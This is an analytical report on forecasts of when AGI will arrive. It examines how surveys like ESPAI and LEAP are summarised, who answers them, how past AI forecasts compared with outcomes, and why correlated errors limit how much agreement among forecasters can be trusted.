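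*A major flaw* also objects that the slowest scenario was already ambitious, and that this may have pulled people's answers upwards. There was no scenario in which AI barely improved. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Either way, someone who expected stagnation had to choose the slow scenario, which included robots that unload dishwashers.

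LEAP's 2026 question about AGI asked for a probability, but the answer still depended on the panel's verdict. A panelist who expects her colleagues to keep raising their standard for AGI should therefore give a lower probability than her own belief would suggest.

### From thousands of answers to one date

ESPAI's 2047 is the year in which the mean of all respondents' probabilities reaches 50%, not the date that the middle researcher gave. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve whose shape depends on two numbers, to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities. They then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year.

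A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly, but usually not three. Adamczewski found very poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, when he switched to curves that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed.

The choice between mean and median matters more. Suppose five researchers give 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% as the chance of HLMI by 2040. The mean is about 32%, but the median is 5%. For 2100 they give 10%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100%, so the mean is about 75% and the median is 95%. The median is lower than the mean for the early date and higher for the later one, which is the pattern Adamczewski found for HLMI, FAOL and the four individual occupations. Using the median makes the group look more certain about the timing, though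 the individual answers are the same.

Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because some respondents wrote "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is therefore about 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years.

Adamczewski compares three ways of summarising the 2023 answers:

| Questions used | Combined by | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
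|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (tasks) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL (occupations) | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, equally weighted | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His figure of 2110 for FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116. The method gives a year as late as 2843 because a large group of respondents thought full automation was extremely unlikely for centuries, which keeps the mean probability below 80% until then.

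The headline date of 2073 comes mostly from combining the two questions. For each question separately, Adamczewski's method gives nearly the same 50% date as the original method. Using the median mainly changes the dates for probabilities above and below 50%, and he has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

He is more confident about pooling the questions, because otherwise writers can choose the date that suits them. Of the 20 articles he looked at that cited the survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only HLMI. Pooling would stop writers from choosing, but readers who saw only the combined date of 2073 wouldn't know that the two questions got different answers when they should have got the same one. Writers should give both dates where there is room.

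None of these dates shows how much the researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's pooled data, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. The shaded band in Grace and colleagues' chart is much narrower because it shows how precisely they measured the average, though a casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinion. The band narrowed in 2023 because they had more respondents.

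### Who answers

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 1,600 messages bounced, and 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. The rate was 17% in 2022, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives 21% for 2016. Such rates are normal for large surveys of specialists, but the people who answered could still differ considerably from those who didn't.

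The organisers kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI's future wouldn't be especially tempted to respond. They also tested a $50 reward on a small group, found that it raised the response rate substantially, and offered it to everyone. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. Enthusiasts and worriers therefore probably didn't dominate the survey, but most of the forecasts came from people who hadn't given the subject much thought.

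The headline number of respondents can also mislead. Only 1,714 usable answers went into the HLMI date and 774 into the FAOL date. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey gave people different questions at random, so the lower counts don't mean that thousands of people refused to answer.

Who is invited affects the result even if everyone replies. In 2016, Asian respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years and North Americans in 74. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia also gave significantly earlier dates in both later rounds. If a conference attracts more authors from China, the average forecast could therefore become earlier without anyone changing their mind.

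LEAP's organisers invited prominent people rather than everyone in a field. Their expert lists had about 4,000 names, and 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement whose members often worry about risks from AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents.

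Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others until the group resembles the original list. The results barely changed. That is reassuring about Effective Altruism, since there were plenty of respondents on both sides, but less so about the companies, because most of their employees didn't answer. Weighting assumes that those employees think like the few who did, and the ones with the most worrying information may also be the least free to talk.

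Selection can matter far more when people volunteer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the median attendee put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster in the 40–60% range. The organisers based their question on one from ESPAI, to which the median AI researcher had answered 5%. The wording, answer format and date also differed, but people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are unlikely to be representative of any wider group.

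### Asking the public

Public surveys have the same problems, and many don't ask for a date. LEAP is an exception. Its organisers first invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on their earlier studies, then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people with no education beyond high school. About 1,400 members of the public took part in the first waves, and the organisers weighted their answers to match the US population. Weighting can correct for age or income, but people who stick with long forecasting studies are probably unusual in other ways.

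In the spring of 2026, the public's median forecast for when AI would succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026, the three groups nearly agreed. The public said 3 hours, experts 3.4 and superforecasters 3.5.

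The public's two answers are hard to reconcile. The best model was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, so the public expected the figure to double to 3 hours in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes fewer than one and a half more doublings, yet their other answer, 2037, allows more than ten years for it. These are medians of separate questions, so perhaps no respondent held both views. Still, 2037 looks more like a vague sense of "quite far off" than a considered estimate. The experts' answers also imply a slowdown, but a much milder one.

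Many people, including some AI researchers, also find probabilities hard to use. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about when AI might have experiences of its own, began by explaining that 50% means equally likely to happen or not and that 0% means never. About 200 of the roughly 2,750 researchers who answered ESPAI's timing questions gave lower probabilities for later years, which is inconsistent because an event that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043.

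How a question is asked matters most when the probabilities are very small. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Because the format and the examples changed together, it isn't clear how much each contributed to the difference.

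No way of expressing a probability eliminates the effect of format on people's answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies, such as 5 in every 1,000, for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It warns against comparing "1 in X" figures, because some readers think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500 since 700 is the larger number.

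Timeline surveys have the same problem with early dates. When ESPAI respondents gave a probability for FAOL within ten years, the median answer was 0%. Most who answered 0% presumably didn't mean it was impossible, but their answers don't show whether they meant 1 in 300 or 1 in a million. A government deciding whether to prepare for a very early date would need to know which.

### Before quoting a survey median

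The sentence "experts expect AGI by 2047" names the wrong event and leaves out when the researchers answered. Before repeating it, a reader should also check whether the organisers tried other wordings, how many people answered this question, who was invited, and how widely the answers varied.

A fairer version would be "In October 2023, AI researchers gave on average a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That date was 2040 or 2057 depending on the answer format, and 2116 when the question was about occupations." This is too long for a headline, and for short summaries Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the probability curve instead of the 50% point. In his pooled figures, the researchers gave full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

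## How accurate have the forecasts been so far?

Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's scores on hard tests would rise and how much revenue AI companies would earn, but they were right to expect little change in employment. The heads of AI companies have more often expected too much too soon. Almost all the forecasts that can be checked so far looked no more than about three years ahead, so none of these results directly test a forecast of AGI.

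### Older predictions

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level. They concluded that experts contradicted one another considerably, and that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. AI Impacts, in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), warned that errors in the analysis cast doubt on the comparison with non-experts. Even if the two groups give the same dates, the non-experts may have got theirs from the experts.

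AI Impacts still expected published dates to be too early. People who are hopeful about a field are more likely to join it, and AI Impacts guessed that this makes a group's median date around two decades earlier. Optimistic predictions are also more likely to be published, which it thought shifts the dates earlier by less than another decade. It gave little weight to the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just before they die.

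These were guesses that could not be checked, since human-level AI had not arrived. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues still listed the over-representation of optimists as a limitation of expert surveys. Recent short-range forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. This is some evidence against an optimistic bias but doesn't refute it, because someone can underestimate AI's exam scores for next year and still expect AGI too soon, if exams turn out to be easier for AI than the other things AGI requires.

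The 2016 round of ESPAI is easier to check because its 352 respondents gave dates for 32 narrower milestones. In 2023, Alexander judged that they had got the overall pace "just right". By then AI could write high-school essays but could not yet fold laundry or win at Angry Birds. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, concluded that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both verdicts can be correct, because the 2016 milestones covered robots and games as well as language.

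### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, gave probabilities for precisely described events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

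| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1, and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

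The superforecasters gave these four outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and all four happened. The same improvement in language models probably caused all of them, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent errors would be.

The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

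In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect enthusiasm for their subject as well as knowledge of it.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like dropping from the middle of a class to the bottom 3%.

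Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" method, but the median didn't beat the extended trend.

The choice of questions somewhat favored the simple methods. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and forecasts that assume continuity tend to do well on both. AI test scores were changing faster, so the overall result doesn't show that a straight line would have predicted the olympiad gold medal. Given that result, a government paying for short-range forecasts should still ask to see the plain trend alongside them, in case the experts have added nothing.

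### LEAP's first results

Some forecasts from LEAP, the expert panel that began in 2025, can already be checked against outcomes. Todd, who joined the panel that August, compared several of them with events in October 2026. The table combines his figures with those of the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2026 | Todd 32%, more than most panelists | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
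| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | Median expert 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists, end of 2025 | Most panelists 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

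Todd had also forecast 97% on FrontierMath for 2030. AI nearly got there in September 2026, more than three years early.

The programming forecast went out of date even faster. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult coding problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%.

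A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% meant five. When panelists answered, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems that no model had solved before. This makes the jump less dramatic, although the 53% that Todd reports for the end of the year would be eight problems on a set that size.

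The median also doesn't show that some forecasters did better. A quarter of the superforecasters had said AI would reach at least 60% by 2030, and the 2025 outcome surprised them much less than it surprised forecasters near the median.

The panel correctly forecast how much the time horizon would improve but expected the improvement to come later than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting answers when METR published the figure of just over three hours. By then, the public's forecast for the whole of 2026 had already come true.

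Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. He also underestimated the importance of small gains in low test scores. If scores are doubling, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as more like going from 10% to 12%.

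His review covers only a handful of questions, so it doesn't measure the whole panel's accuracy. He also has a stake in the result, because in March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. However, the panelists made their forecasts before anyone knew the answers, and he reports his own failures. These include his forecast that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, which may turn out too high.

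### A mathematics problem expected around 2054

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, researchers in a new round of ESPAI estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the round's results.

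In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

A median of 2054 allows for an earlier date. Someone who assumed the same chance every year, with the total reaching 50% in 2054, would have given a solution by September 2026 about a 4% chance. Events with a 4% chance do happen, so this one result can't prove that the researchers reasoned badly. But the previous round gives little sign that their forecasts were getting closer. VentureBeat reported that the answer in 2023 was 27 years, which means about 2050. After another year of progress in AI, the estimate was slightly later.

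People who followed AI more closely did only somewhat better. Murphy and colleagues report that the LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is easier than AI solving one itself, since it could include helping a human mathematician. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and its ability to come up with new ideas.

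Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

### Forecasts that were close, or too high

Some forecasters did not underestimate how quickly AI test scores would rise. At the start of 2025, 421 people took part in the AI Digest's open survey about the coming year, which the research organisation Epoch AI later analysed. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

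| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
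| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact, but the one for SWE-bench was too high. The forecasters had some help with FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, and the organisers later added o3's results to the form. Predicting a rise to 40% was less impressive after that than it would have been when the top score was 2%.

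Even so, this self-selected crowd of enthusiasts forecast FrontierMath scores better than most of LEAP's panelists did several months later. The enthusiasts expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, and they were right, while most of the panelists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The last estimate on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* was 42.4%, from 22 forecasters, though they could revise their forecasts during the year.

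The enthusiasts were much less accurate about revenue, which came in at nearly twice their forecast. Part of the reason was that the survey form gave OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, and by December the companies' combined total was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

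The respondents also misjudged a danger that governments care about, giving a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. Many argued that a model would struggle to invent a new threat, but a model could also reach "high" by giving people with basic training enough help to create a known one. The respondents did better on cybersecurity and on models' ability to act independently. They thought a higher rating was more likely than not in each area, and OpenAI raised both ratings.

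An earlier tournament also produced different errors for different kinds of question. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, with cash prizes. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) graded the 69 of the 111 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated AI systems' test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Across all the graded questions, Prieto found no bias in either direction.

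The forecasts earned an average log score of 0.70, compared with an average of 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and spreading probability evenly over the allowed range would score zero. Prieto also doubted that every question was a good measure of AI progress. One of the computing measures was a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

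Forecasts of small economic effects have held up so far. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

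The executives' limited use of AI helps to explain this. More than two thirds of them used it regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. They expect larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting jobs by 0.7%, whereas their employees expect it to add jobs.

Forecasters deserve little credit for predicting "no big effect yet", because large economies rarely change much in a year or two. Almost anyone could have safely made that prediction, whether they expected AGI in 2028 or 2080.

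### What company leaders predicted

The most quoted predictions have done badly. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that grades public predictions, covers twelve that came due in 2025. Nine of them overestimated AI progress. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" the next year.

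Some of these claims were too vague to mark clearly as true or false. The review marks Amodei's as false "in the relevant sense", on the grounds that the number of lines isn't a useful measure of who writes the code. It calls Musk's "mostly false" but notes that AI's uneven abilities make a verdict difficult. The only claim it marks as correct without qualification is Marcus's prediction that no single system would complete more than four tasks from a list of difficult ones by the end of 2025.

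AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports similar results from a very small sample. Of its five settled forecasts, only the one about a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad came true. The four misses were the claims by Amodei and Musk, a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and a prediction by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

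Neither list is a fair sample of what leaders believe. The ledger deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions", and people who make striking claims about next year are more likely than others to expect striking progress.

Todd judges the leaders more kindly because he considers how late their predictions came true. Over the 18 months he reviewed, anyone who heard "in six months" and assumed six to 18 months would have done well. Marking predictions only as true or false doesn't show how far off they were. In 2024 Aidan McLau, another forecaster in the yearly review, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The review marks this as false, but if the Navier–Stokes solution holds, he was only about nine months too early, while the median researcher in ESPAI was 28 years too late.

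For a government, being nine months early is usually a much smaller mistake than being 28 years late. But Todd's rule comes from a short period of unusually fast progress, and Hinton's prediction about radiologists is wrong even under the rule. The rule would turn the leaders' forecasts of AGI within one to four years into a range of one to twelve years. The 18-month record doesn't show that it holds over periods that long.

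### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecaster can also be too confident. If she gives 90% intervals for many quantities, about nine in ten of them should contain the true value. If only half do, her intervals are too narrow, even if her central guesses are neither too high nor too low on average.

In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One was what percentage of other participants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. When he plotted the answers, he saw that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever happened.

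He could tell without waiting for 2027 because the intervals didn't overlap enough. Suppose five of ten people say that AI will beat between 40% and 60% of participants, and the other five say between 80% and 95%. These ranges don't overlap, so at most five of the ten people can be right, whatever the result.

Good forecasters might all be unlucky on a single question. But if that happens on question after question, the group's intervals can't contain the truth 90% of the time. Carlini found overconfidence on all his questions. People who expected AGI soon were overconfident, and so were people who thought language models would never be useful.

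Respondents could have given wider ranges. Someone who had no idea could have answered "0 to 100" and been certain of being right. Some set an upper limit below 50% for the programming contest, although Carlini thinks a model already available when he published the questions would probably have beaten half the participants in some contest. A few were 90% confident that the value of the leading AI companies would fall between $300 billion and $500 billion, while one more cautious respondent answered $2 billion to $20 trillion.

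These were website readers with no prize to win, and professionals might take more care. But Prieto found a similar problem in the Metaculus tournament, which offered prizes. If forecasts are well calibrated, the outcome should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. When Metaculus forecasters expected too much, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th. On an earlier, smaller set of yes-or-no questions, he found very weak evidence that forecasters were underconfident, so the problem may not affect every kind of question.

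An official who receives a 90% range for some measure of AI progress should therefore assume that the range is probably too narrow, though the evidence doesn't reliably show by how much.

### How far ahead the graded forecasts looked

Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead, but the forecasts were not good at either distance. The XPT results extend the record to about three years, and the 2016 milestones that Alexander reviewed extend it to six or seven. When researchers gave 2047 as their date for HLMI, they were forecasting 24 years ahead, much further than any of these forecasts.

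In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher test scores than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in the two groups' accuracy. The 2025 results therefore don't show which group to believe about HLMI, and separate evidence is needed to tell whether short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts.

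## Does agreement among the methods make them more believable?

Agreement makes the methods somewhat more believable, but much less than you would expect from the number of forecasters. Since 2020, surveys of researchers, forecasting platforms and quantitative models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. This would be strong evidence if the forecasts were independent, but many forecasters use the same measurements, read one another's work and react to the same news, so they can all be wrong for the same reason.

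### What averaging can't remove

Averaging forecasts reduces error when forecasters make unrelated mistakes, because guesses that are too early offset guesses that are too late, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

The correlation, r, measures how closely two forecasters' errors go together. At r = 0, one forecaster's error tells you nothing about the other's, and at r = 1 they make the same error every time. Suppose n forecasters have errors with the same variance, s² (the square of their typical size), and every pair has the same correlation. To find the variance of the average error, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) shared terms, each worth rs², and divide by n²:

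variance of the average = (ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The (1 − r)/n part shrinks as more forecasters join, but r stays. The average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that the crowd is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.3, 300 experts are about as informative as 3.3 independent ones (300/90.7). If the correlation between any two methods' errors is 0.6, four methods are about as informative as 1.4 independent ones (4/2.8).

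| Number of forecasts | Worth if r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 300 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If each expert's date is typically off by ten years, the average of 300 independent experts would typically be off by about seven months. If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically be off by five and a half years, and adding another 300 experts would barely reduce the error. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) describes such upper limits on precision as "remarkably low".

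Correlation also makes unanimous agreement weaker evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, they would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden scores that decided whether each adviser was right, all 14 were wrong about once in 66 questions.

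The values 0.3 and 0.6 are illustrative, but studies elsewhere have measured similar correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among members of human forecasting crowds. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2025) reports an average of about 0.6 among models that predicted COVID-19 cases for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also sorts the models into four families and reports an average correlation of 0.91 within a family.

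The agency's combined COVID-19 forecast was only 1% more accurate than the best single model, but combining was still useful because nobody knew beforehand which model would be best. Compared with assuming that the latest figure would stay the same, the median model reduced the error by 13% and the combined forecast reduced it by 34%.

Nobody seems to have measured r for AI timelines. Researchers would need the same forecasters or methods to answer many of the same questions, and could check whether their errors rise and fall together once the outcomes were known. Short-range questions could supply those outcomes, but surveys, platforms and models rarely forecast the same ones. Errors about next year's test scores may also be more or less correlated than errors about AGI.

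They would also need a lot of questions. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) shows that, with no limits on how experts' information can be correlated, the number of past cases needed to combine their forecasts well grows exponentially with the number of experts. Using one r for every pair avoids that problem, but it would hide families like the ones among the COVID-19 models.

### How forecasters come to share errors

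The clearest example of a shared error is in two influential models, Cotra's from 2020 and Tom Davidson's 2023 update, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that both assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of six image-recognition models, and said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. When John Crox put newer figures from Epoch AI into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Because both models made the same mistake, they were not separate evidence for AGI around the middle of the century.

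Today's forecasters share other measurements. The time-horizon series appears in the AI Futures Project's original model, in LEAP's questions and in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). LEAP, Metaculus and the AI Digest survey all asked about FrontierMath. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid to have that test developed and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. An inflated score would have misled all three groups of forecasters, though OpenAI's funding and access don't show that any score was inflated.

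Forecasters also borrow conclusions from one another. Sam Clarke, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked people in an open survey whose views they relied on for AI timelines. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra. *AI timelines deference*, a short analysis of the replies, groups Cotra, her report and two other people into an "Open Philanthropy cluster" with highly correlated views. Deferring to someone who has studied a question for longer is sensible, but someone who asked ten of these respondents for a date might have heard Cotra's several times.

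Cotra's change of mind shows how hard it is to separate one person's view from another's. She moved her median to 2040 in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, and attributed most of the change to further thought and conversations with people rather than to events in the world. She also noted that very short timelines had become much more common on the online forum LessWrong. Forecasters have since moved to even earlier dates, so the people she talked to may have been right, but her new date partly reflected their views.

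The XPT's reciprocal scoring, which rewarded matching another group's forecasts, may have encouraged the same thing. The superforecasters' forecasts may have converged because good arguments persuaded them, or because they learned what the others would predict.

The field is also small, and the same names recur across forecasts. 80,000 Hours lists the forecasts of Samotsvety, a team of especially successful superforecasters, separately from those of other groups, but one of Samotsvety's leaders, Eli Lifland, also worked on *AI 2027*. Open Philanthropy published both Cotra's and Davidson's models, and Murphy and colleagues list it among the funders of LEAP. The RAND review thanks Cotra and Kokotajlo for their feedback. It also thanks Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-authored the LEAP report and has argued that AI will spread slowly. So the people in this circle know one another's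 arguments, even though they don't all agree.

Some forecasters have a financial incentive to make similar predictions. The companies that invest most in AI often make the boldest forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues warn that investment and forecasts can reinforce each other. A company forecasts AGI, raises money and builds data centres, and then observers cite the data centres as evidence that well-informed people expect AGI. Executives may also spend because they fear falling behind a rival, regardless of when they expect AGI to arrive. On prediction markets with few traders, people with a stake in AI companies could move the price of a long-range question to influence public opinion, though the review gives no example of anyone doing so.

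The same review rates capital investment as a highly robust signal and says its ratings account for how independent each signal is. This rating seems too high, because the signal is partly circular.

Career incentives can also push dates later. A researcher who wants colleagues to take her seriously may hesitate to publish a date that sounds absurdly early. If some forecasters had a reason to forecast early dates and others late ones, averaging their forecasts would cancel part of the bias. It is hard to know how much these incentives matter, because few people say that concern for their reputation affected their forecast.

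Finally, forecasters react to the same releases. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, and the researchers' date for HLMI and Samotsvety's forecast both moved considerably earlier. In 2025, the news led forecasters to expect slower timelines. After the release of GPT-5, Redwood Research lowered its probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. Kokotajlo moved his date to about 2030, and the Metaculus forecast moved two years later over the year to February 2026. Later in 2026, Kokotajlo and the Metaculus community went back to earlier dates.

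### When every date moves the same way

In their main findings, Sarma and colleagues write that the consistency of the shift to earlier dates "across independent methods strengthens the signal". Later they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, "which can lead to correlated errors". Both statements can be true, but the more weight we give this warning, the less the consistency strengthens the signal.

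The review also cites an "independent European policy assessment", which covers the same evidence and concludes that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND published both. A second team can catch mistakes in the first team's reasoning, but misleading evidence will probably mislead both teams.

There is still a good argument for taking the shift toward earlier dates seriously. Forecasters can move together without copying one another because they are responding to the same evidence, as when astronomers in ten countries track an asteroid and all raise their estimate of the chance that it will hit the Earth. The formula concerns correlated *errors*, and perfect forecasters would always move together without making errors. Most recent forecasts of AI test scores were too low, so moving the dates earlier looks like a sensible correction.

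People with different interests also gave similar answers. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences, rarely statistically significant, between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. If company hype were driving the forecasts, we might expect the industry group's forecasts to differ more from the others. But most of the invited staff at the top AI companies never answered, which weakens this evidence.

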